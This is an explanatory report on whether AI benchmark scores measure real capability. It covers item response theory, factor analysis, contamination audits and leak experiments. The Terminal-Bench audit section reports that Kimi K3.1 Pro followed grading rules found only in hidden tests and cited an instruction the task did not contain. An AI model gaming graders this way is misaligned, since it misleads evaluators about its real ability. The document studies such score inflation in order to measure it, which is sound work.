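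A standard model of test items, the Rasch model, puts ability and difficulty on one scale:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer, P, is 50%. A model with ability 0 has a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 1. Suppose its developer prepares it for one type of item, which raises its effective ability by 1.5 on that type only. Its chance on an item of that type with difficulty 1 rises to 62%. The table compares it with an unprepared model whose ability really is 1.5.

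| System | Chance on the practised type | Chance on other items of difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 0, unprepared | 27% | 27% |
| Ability 0, prepared for one type | 62% | 27% |
| Ability 1.5, unprepared | 62% | 62% |

If the test contains only items of the practised type, nobody can tell the prepared model from the more able one. If half the items are of other types, the prepared model scores about 45% overall. The Rasch model would convert this score to an ability of about 0.8 and predict 45% on both halves. The actual results, 62% on the practised half and 27% on the other, would show that something was wrong.

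By the same calculation, if practice had raised the model's ability itself to 1.5, its chance of a correct answer would be 62% on both types of item, and it would be correct to infer greater ability from the higher score. But the method cannot distinguish a real gain in ability from an inflated score if the developer prepared the model for every type of item in the test. The scores would then fit the Rasch model perfectly, and only evidence from outside the test could show that they were inflated.

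Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for such failures of invariance in real scores. They first tried to compare models that might have seen a benchmark with models too old to have seen it, as one might compare coached and uncoached pupils. In a dataset of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no uncoached group, because almost every model came out later than the benchmark. They therefore compared each model's results on the original questions with its results on paraphrases.

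Models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test items scored 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after adjustment for the paraphrases' difficulty. However, 47 public models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a correlation of 0.997. This is reassuring about memorised wording, but less so about other kinds of preparation. Xiao and Cheng's main comparison did not detect models trained on the paraphrases; they detected those models only with newly written questions. The comparison also cannot detect practice on a general type of question, because that would help with both versions.

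Invariance can also fail between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of questions in English and other languages, after correcting for overall differences. On average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, and 31.8% of those in MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. Scores in Swahili and English may therefore measure somewhat different things, even when the questions are translations of each other.

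### What benchmark designers report

Benchmark designers often provide little of the evidence this view requires. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

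Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only about two in five benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. To compare models, 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a difference in scores was due to chance.

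A little over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, by a generous standard that counted designers' own suggestions that their tasks captured what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures depend on judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The figures still suggest that many benchmarks are published with a claim about a capability and little evidence to support it.

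### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Some researchers have tried to supply the missing evidence by analysing many benchmarks together. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests, looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Maimon and colleagues applied it to 60 models and 44 benchmarks, with the models in the role of people. They assumed that each score is a sum of the form

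score = (skill 1 × loading 1) + (skill 2 × loading 2) + ... + remainder

A skill is a property of the model, and a loading measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that skill. The remainder is whatever is specific to the benchmark.

They found eight skills, including understanding long documents, following instructions and graduate-level reasoning. Some groupings were unexpected. For example, mathematics problems shared a skill with a test of faithful summaries, and the researchers suggest that both reward exactness. They named the skills afterwards with help from two language models, so a label like "graduate-level reasoning" is an interpretation of a pattern in the scores.

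The number of skills found also depends on the method. Maimon and colleagues found eight by keeping every factor that accounted for more variation than a single benchmark would. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number, and an earlier study of 29 models found three. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied a stricter rule, keeping only factors that stood out from what random numbers would produce, and found one.

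Zhu asked whether benchmarks of paid work measure anything that academic ones do not. The main analysis used July 2026 data from a public leaderboard, covering 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of these were economic benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and GDPval, a set of professional tasks. These four did not form a factor of their own under the strict rule, which suggests that they measure the same thing as the others.

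However, a predictive test indicated that the scores contain useful information that a single number leaves out. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, the plain average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variation. Three separate factors explained 80.8%, a small gain but larger than chance would easily produce.

The two tests can disagree because they require different amounts of evidence. In a small school, for example, physics and chemistry marks may follow pupils' overall marks so closely that no separate science factor shows up, yet a pupil's physics mark could still improve a guess at their chemistry mark. Zhu recommends running both tests and reporting which one a benchmark passed. The predictive result is fragile, however, because it reversed with another family of prediction methods. It also does not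 show that economic benchmarks add anything to academic ones, because the predictions for each economic benchmark drew on the other three.

### General ability or shared preparation

One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks in Zhu's data had in common. A model's release date explained about half of the differences in this factor, so the factor may not be general ability, as psychologists call the corresponding factor in people. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar factor on an older leaderboard and concluded that it largely stood for model size.

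Newer and larger models may well have more general ability, but their developers have also had longer to learn which benchmarks buyers look at and to make practice material for them. Suppose three equally able models have had one, two and three months of preparation for ten popular benchmarks. The third model will probably score highest on all ten and the first lowest. Factor analysis would then find one strong factor, which would reflect preparation. Preparation is a less likely source of the general factor in people's test scores, because few people practise for every subtest.

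Unequal preparation does not seem to fully explain the leading factor. If it did, the factor should have weakened when Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same practice. The factor grew stronger, though it may mostly have reflected the models' size.

Model size explains only part of the correlation between tasks. According to Zhu, when Kearns adjusted each score for model size, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences a few capabilities and those capabilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis better than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

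Factor analysis uses only the pattern of scores, so it cannot show whether the rest of the overlap comes from ability or preparation. A factor that predicted success on tasks no developer had prepared for would be better evidence of ability.

### Predicting which items a model will get right

Zhou and colleagues tried to make scores predictive by rating the questions before looking at how models did on them. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, each running from 0 to 5+. In one question from psychology, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the task is to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

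GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people. The researchers then defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, as in the Rasch model. Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 on knowledge of natural science, with 62% accuracy on the relevant questions. If the researchers had repeated the hardest questions many times, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would have stayed at 4.3. The ability estimate also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, unlike the results of factor analysis.

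For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple program to predict success on a question from the question's ratings. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The program averaged 84% for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. The view needs evidence like this, because it shows that results on one set of benchmarks helped predict performance on others.

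It is weaker evidence about the effects of training. Developers may have prepared their models for both the old and new benchmarks, and the effects of that preparation would then carry over between them just as ability does. The researchers included a scale for how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the web or in textbooks, but GPT-4o assigned the ratings from the question itself, and nobody checked them against the models' training data.

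### Tests made for people

Sühr and colleagues object to a common shortcut in this approach, which is to give a model a psychological test validated on humans and interpret the score as if it were a person's. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. A test's items and scoring were fitted to a particular human population, and the trait may not exist in a machine in the same form.

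This can easily go wrong with personality tests, where a model that gives the same answer to everything can look like an average person. Many of these tests ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring for some of them. If a model answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the second answer counts as 2, and the average is 3. In one large sample, human averages for the main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66.

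*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a similar approach to tests of sexism, racism and morality. Psychologists had checked that, in people, these tests gave consistent results and measured what they were meant to. According to Sühr and colleagues, the tests did not work for language models, whose scores did not match their behaviour in related tasks.

Researchers can answer this objection by gathering the evidence on machines directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that nobody should simply apply human tests to models, but they want to borrow psychology's methods of validation. Sühr and colleagues also call for tests designed for AI and validated on it. A hospital can check whether a model's benchmark score predicts correct diagnoses without knowing whether the model reasons as doctors do. The objection therefore rules out relying on evidence gathered from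 humans, but it does not show that psychology's methods cannot validate a benchmark.

Validating a benchmark like a psychological test makes broad claims harder to support. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that a claim about a hidden capability needs a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to others. Without one, researchers cannot say which tests should give similar results. Psychologists have spent decades developing such theories for people, but no comparable account exists of how language models work.

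Evidence about models also goes out of date faster than evidence about people. Psychologists can use a well-validated test for years because the people who take it change slowly. Developers release new models every few months, and Zhou and colleagues note that factor studies only months apart found different factors. If a benchmark predicts real work, developers have a reason to prepare their models for it, just as schools prepared students for tests that had worked well before anyone attached consequences to them. Researchers who validated a benchmark on one generation of models would then have to validate it again on the next.

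## How much of a score comes from test items seen in training

The crudest way to prepare a model for a benchmark is to train it on the test items. If most of a typical score came from items seen in training, rankings would mainly reflect which models had seen the most test items, and validating the scores would be pointless.

It is easy to confuse whether a test item was in the training data, whether the model can recite it, and whether the model's score depends on having seen it. A model may be trained on a question once among trillions of words and retain nothing useful. A model that can recite a question and its answer might have solved it anyway. A model may also have learned only that the answer to a certain question is 76, which raises its score even if it can't reproduce the question.

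### Test items in the training data

In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, a language model for German and English, and published much of its training data. People who examined the data found reworded questions, in English and machine-translated German, from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. The developers' paper, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the leak and explained how it happened.

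The questions were in a dataset called QA-base, which the developers had meant to fill with paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. That would have been training on the test task. But their software selected all data labeled "train". GPQA has no training set, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, gives a benchmark's only file that label by default. The same mistake let in test items from three other benchmarks, none of which the developers had used to evaluate Soofi S.

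During the stage of training that included QA-base, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same stage, its score rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and technical subjects. Droste and colleagues concluded that the leak inflated the score so slowly that nobody could have distinguished the effect from real improvement by watching the curve.

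They do not estimate how many points the leak added, but a comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture as Soofi S, gives a hint. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. On similar tests the two were nearly level, with Soofi S 1.1 points ahead on MMLU's science and technical subjects and 0.2 behind on MMLU-Pro. The leak may therefore explain much of the 9.6-point lead, although the models' training data also differed in other ways.

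The consortium withdrew its GPQA results. It now checks each dataset against a list of approved files and searches its training data for strings of words that also occur in its tests. The list would have prevented this leak, but the search might have missed it, because a reworded or translated question shares few such strings with the original.

Outsiders found the problem because the data were public. For most models, they have to rely on indirect evidence, and their estimates vary greatly with the method. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied two methods to the same 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of the questions, a web search found both the correct answer and much of the wording. The researchers then asked six models to fill in a missing word or a missing wrong answer, and this test flagged 72.5% of the questions on average. The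 first figure covers only what is on the web, and the second includes some good guesses, since a competent reader can often supply a missing word from context.

### Reciting other test items

The test that showed ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproducing HumanEval is more convincing, because the prompt contains no part of the item the researchers are looking for. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied this test to four public base models from Chinese companies, using 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and science. Each prompt had three to eight solved examples, followed by a test question. The researchers compared whatever the model wrote after its answer, up to a length limit, with the rest of the test set.

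In one run, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from OpenBookQA, a benchmark of elementary science and common sense, and then wrote 15 more questions. Fourteen matched test items completely, including the options and the correct answer, and were in the same order as in the test set. On HumanEval, both ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced a problem, including the original author's misspelling "examble".

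The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any options or other accompanying text, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. On programming benchmarks, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count. For GSM8K, the question and the final number were enough. The table shows the share of items that leaked under this rule on seven of the benchmarks. MBPP contains short programming exercises, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

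| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even this rule can produce false alarms. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, all four models appeared to leak between 12% and 15% of the items. WinoGrande's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can produce the other without having seen it before. The researchers do not treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

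The rule can also miss leaks. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but tests the answers more thoroughly, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but it reproduced both the text and the reference solution for only 6.1%. HumanEval+ therefore counts as almost entirely clean, even though the same problems count as almost entirely leaked in HumanEval. According to the paper, a leak rate of zero does not prove that the training data were clean.

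### What the adjusted score can show

The researchers then recalculated each score, counting every leaked item as wrong but keeping it in the total. They call the result the Anti-Hack score. Over the 20 benchmarks, DeepSeek's average fell from 78.0% to 76.5%, Hy3's from 79.9% to 78.6% and MiMo's from 80.0% to 75.0%. ERNIE's fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last.

Marking a leaked item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak. Even on this harshest assumption, the detected leaks account for at most 1.5 points of DeepSeek's and Hy3's averages, so the adjusted scores are useful evidence for those two models. The same assumption makes ERNIE's adjusted score much harder to interpret.

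The test detected 80.1% of GSM8K items as leaked, and marking those items wrong cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The drop is so large mainly because even a perfect model could then score only 19.9%. ERNIE scored 17.2 of those 19.9 points, so it solved about 86% of the items not detected as leaked, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. The paper does not make this calculation, but its figures allow it for any benchmark, and the table gives the results for ERNIE.

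| Benchmark | Reported score | Adjusted score | Correct on leaked items | Correct on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |
| MMLU | 86.9% | 80.6% | 92% | 87% |

If ERNIE had solved the leaked GSM8K items at the same rate as the other items, it would have scored about 86%, so the leak would have added about 5 points rather than 74. On GPQA-Main, it would have scored about 50% instead of 59%, putting it close to the other three models, which scored 48% to 51%. The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks lowers ERNIE's average by only about one point and leaves it in first place.

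These estimates may well be too favorable to ERNIE. It reproduced test items in order, which suggests that its training data included whole test files. Some or all of the "other" items could then have leaked undetected, in which case the 86% would be inflated too.

The matching rule has the opposite bias. An item counts as leaked only if the model writes the correct answer as well as the question, which selects items the model was likely to get right. Under a looser rule that requires only the question, 44.6% of GPQA-Main counts as leaked, and ERNIE's advantage on leaked items shrinks from 26 points to 16. Leaked items may also have been easier anyway.

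On MATH-500, where the strict rule found no leaks in any of the models, ERNIE scored 74.6% and the next best model 69.2%. This makes it hard to believe that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. Its last place in the adjusted ranking mainly reflects how much test material it could recite. The leaks may have raised its average by one point or by far more, and we can't tell which from a test of recitation.

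### Grading rules that a model was not given

A model can also use knowledge of a test without reciting a whole item. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published an audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on Terminal-Bench. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that in 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests, as if they were in its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, the newer model still followed the rule. This is evidence that the model depended on the rule as well as recalling it.

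The researchers repeated the leak test's audit on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. An automatic judge looked for hidden rules that were neither in the instructions nor in anything the agent had read while working. It found them on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning so that it began to list its instructions, the judge found hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

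In one of these tasks, the Bach-style harmonisation, the instructions give no vocal ranges, but Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four that the hidden tests check. Choirs have conventional ranges, so a model might guess some of them. A few of the judge's other findings may also be lucky guesses or mistakes, but guessing doesn't easily explain why the judge had so many more findings for the newer model than for the older one.

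In a scientific task, Kimi K3.1 Pro considered adding a correction to its calculation for physical reasons. It left the correction out, citing an instruction that was not in the task, and its result fell within the range the hidden test accepted. A score that includes such passes partly measures knowledge of the grader. Neither the audit's 23.3% nor the repeat's counts show how many passes the model would have lost without that knowledge.

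### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. In each, a model has to fix a reported fault in the code, and hidden tests check the fix. OpenAI created this version in 2024, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

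The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one case, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

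Such faults make a model look worse than it is, the opposite effect of leaks. OpenAI audited problems that were difficult for o3, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solutions, so when a model seemed to recall a lot, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact task details for some problems. Given only a problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the changed line of code and its position in the file.

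Leaks also help a model more when the tests are faulty. If a test requires a name that the problem description doesn't give, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django software, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who follows Django's release notes might know this too, so it is debatable whether this counts as memorizing the test.

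If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score, since 31 is 6.2% of 500. OpenAI gives no estimate. It concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming, but its evidence on leaks shows only that models recall some of the fixes, not how much of a score depends on them. Still, the best models were already within a few points of the limit set by the faulty tests, so OpenAI had good reason to abandon the benchmark even without the leaks.

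### Experiments that leak items on purpose

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on leaked test items by training otherwise identical models with and without them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using small models of 34 million to 344 million weights. They pretrained the models on ordinary web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

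Models trained on 10 copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to almost zero, even after 316 copies. The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems.

The leak affected the models' predictions long before it affected their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this with the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, in this case the reference solutions. For each number of copies they fitted the equation

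L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute used in pretraining, and C₀ and α describe how the loss falls as compute grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. For clean training data, E was 3.594. Almost every model trained on even a single copy had a lower loss than this, so by this measure one copy was worth more than any amount of clean training. The comparison extends a curve from very small models to infinity, so it is only suggestive. Still, one copy changed the predictions clearly and left the scores near zero. A test that detects traces of an item in a model's predictions may therefore say little about its score.

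The length of the solutions is one reason it takes more copies to raise scores. If a model has a 99% chance of recalling each token correctly, it has a 37% chance of completing a 100-token solution without an error, but less than a 2% chance of completing one of 400 tokens. In a multiple-choice test, it has to recall only one letter. The experiment showed a similar pattern when the researchers made the largest model choose its words more randomly. Its accuracy after training on 316 copies fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400.

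Later training can also weaken the effect of leaked test copies. Further training on fresh web text did this by diluting them. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems helped models that had seen few copies of the test, but it increased the loss of models that had seen more than 10, apparently because they forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

These numbers are hard to apply to large models. For the biggest model in the experiment, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. The same 100 copies would be about 0.0005% of the 27 trillion tokens used to train Soofi S. But larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies. The clean models could also solve hardly any MATH problems, so the experiment does not show how much a leak adds when a model can already solve most of a test.

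In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) tested larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, on 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four values for a missing piece of a program. Singh assigned the right one privately, so nobody could work it out from the task. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two sets of extra weights, called adapters, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Singh could then give every task to a version of the model that had seen its answer and to an equally trained version that had not.

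When the models had not seen the answer, they were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the structure of the data or the functions the task used.

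Rewording removed the advantage in the MATH experiment but not in this one, probably because the leaked material was different. Memorised working does not give the right answer once the numbers change, but a model that has memorised a single fact can use it however the question is worded. So stable scores on reworded questions, such as those Xiao and Cheng found for 47 public models, do not rule out that a model learned the answers.

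Singh's results show that a leak can raise a score without helping a model recite the question, but they don't show how large the effect would be on real benchmarks. Singh's models could get the answers only from the leak, whereas a model that has seen a GSM8K problem can often solve it without remembering the answer. Singh also repeated each answer 64 times in training and applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength. Other settings could have produced larger or smaller gains.

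An older approach, which works on finished models, is to write new problems like those in a benchmark and check whether models do worse on them than on the originals. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in 2024. A drop in accuracy can point to a leak, but it can also mean that the new problems are slightly harder, as the new ImageNet photographs probably were. The method also cannot distinguish memory of the test items from practice on very similar ones.

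A developer can avoid these difficulties by retraining the model without the leaked items. For Soofi S, this would mean repeating the later stage of training that included QA-base, which used about a quarter of the model's training tokens. The difference between the two models' GPQA scores would be a direct estimate of how much the leak added.

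## Whether training on similar tasks raises the capability or only the score

In the comparison of 56 models, training on similar tasks explained nearly all of the newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K. That training may have made the newer models better at mathematics in general, or only at GSM8K.

The best defence of training on similar tasks is that people learn by practising too. A student who works through 1,000 algebra problems gets better at algebra, and we accept her exam mark as evidence of that even though she practised on the same kind of problem. By the same reasoning, a model that solves more new problems after practice has become more capable.

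But the model may have learned something narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. Suppose the student practised only equations whose solutions are small whole numbers, and learned to solve them by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. She would do well on any exam made up of such equations and badly on most others. Whether her mark is misleading depends on how far her improvement extends beyond the kind of equation she practised. The table separates four levels of generalisation, using the example of a model trained on some of the programming exercises in MBPP.

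| Furthest level the gain reaches | Example | What this pattern would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The items trained on | The same MBPP exercises | The model memorised answers |
| Other items of the same benchmark | MBPP exercises that were not in training | The model learned this type of exercise, but its score overstates its wider programming ability |
| Other benchmarks of the same ability | HumanEval, which different people wrote | The model probably became better at short programming tasks, unless its developer prepared it for both benchmarks |
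| Real work | Changes to a company's software | The model gained a capability that people can use |

A gain can also shrink from one level to the next without disappearing. If training on similar tasks adds 20 points on unseen MBPP exercises and 5 on comparable benchmarks, the model has improved, but most of the 20-point rise is score inflation, as it was for reading scores in Texas.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

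In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items, which are equivalent but worded differently. They also counted examples that posed a more general problem with the same solution. For instance, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single plain list, and the training data included a differently written program that does this.

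For the search, the researchers converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of training texts. A language model then judged 100 candidates per item from each of five datasets, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first model had flagged.

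Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. They consider these figures lower bounds, partly because the first judge missed up to 30.4% of one type of duplicate in a human-labelled sample. But false alarms could also inflate the figures. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each of 100 unrelated texts, about 63% of items would appear to have a duplicate. False alarms at that rate would not explain the MBPP result, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. For 28.4% of those problems, the single closest text was a duplicate.

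Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The method used for GPT-4, which searches for matching strings of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of those for MBPP. All the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

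It is debatable whether the MBPP duplicates are contamination. Programmers often need to flatten a list, and any good Python course teaches it. If the training data cover nearly everything that MBPP samples from, the model is like the pupil who learned to spell all 10,000 words, and its high score accurately measures its ability on such exercises. This argument applies only to small domains of routine tasks, so it would not justify using an MBPP score to measure how well a model can design new software.

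### Training on half of a benchmark

To see how far the gains extend, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the items in one half, then tested it on the original items in both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked reasoning for the training examples. For each benchmark, they also tested Olmo 3 on a control benchmark meant to require a related ability.

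MuSR, the first of the three, sets reasoning puzzles in stories such as murder mysteries, and its control was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC Challenge, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after fine-tuning. The researchers reworded MuSR and ZebraLogic in several ways, and the table includes one version of each.

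| Training examples | Half used in training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both the training half and the held-out half, so the model had not simply memorised answers. It had learned something that helped with MuSR puzzles in general but apparently not with other detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization. Held-out items from the same benchmark cannot reveal it, because accuracy on them rises as much as on the training items.

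Results on the other benchmarks were less clear. Paraphrases hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic's test items. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the exercises the model had trained on, whereas reworded duplicates helped about equally with both halves. Varied practice seems to have taught the model more than repeating the original text.

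The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the closest training texts that were not duplicates. This had little effect on MuSR and MBPP and lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic. They conclude that gains come from duplication, not from a shared topic. For MuSR, however, even the closest texts were not very similar, and none was a puzzle of the same kind, so the comparison does not show how practice on new puzzles in MuSR's style would affect accuracy.

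### What the control benchmarks could detect

The evidence that gains stopped at the second level depends on the control benchmarks, and two of the three were poor controls. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would score about 24%. A model can improve at detective reasoning and still fail puzzles that are far too hard for it. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, so nobody should expect practice on logic puzzles to help much with it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat control scores only weak evidence against transfer.

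HumanEval was a much better control. Like MBPP, it consists of short Python exercises, and Olmo 3 scored 55.3% on it before fine-tuning, which left room for the score to rise or fall. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises, the model scored 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. This is good evidence of transfer to the third level, although only to a very similar benchmark. The experiment shows that shallow generalization can happen, at least on MuSR, but the gain on HumanEval, the best of its three controls, is evidence of broader generalization.

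Another experiment tried to match the share of semantic duplicates in ordinary training data. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a test item were duplicates of it, so the researchers estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, including four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR puzzles. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles than models trained on clean data.

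The conditions that produced this effect were less natural than the duplication rate suggests. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so they used the rate for MBPP, which consists of very common programming exercises. Four duplicates of each of 125 puzzles also made up 5% of the training examples, and the gains of 10 to 11 points came after ten passes through them. More than half of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The two Qwen models give stronger evidence, since their clean versions improved and the versions trained with duplicates still scored much higher. One of the Qwen models also improved modestly on TrueDetective.

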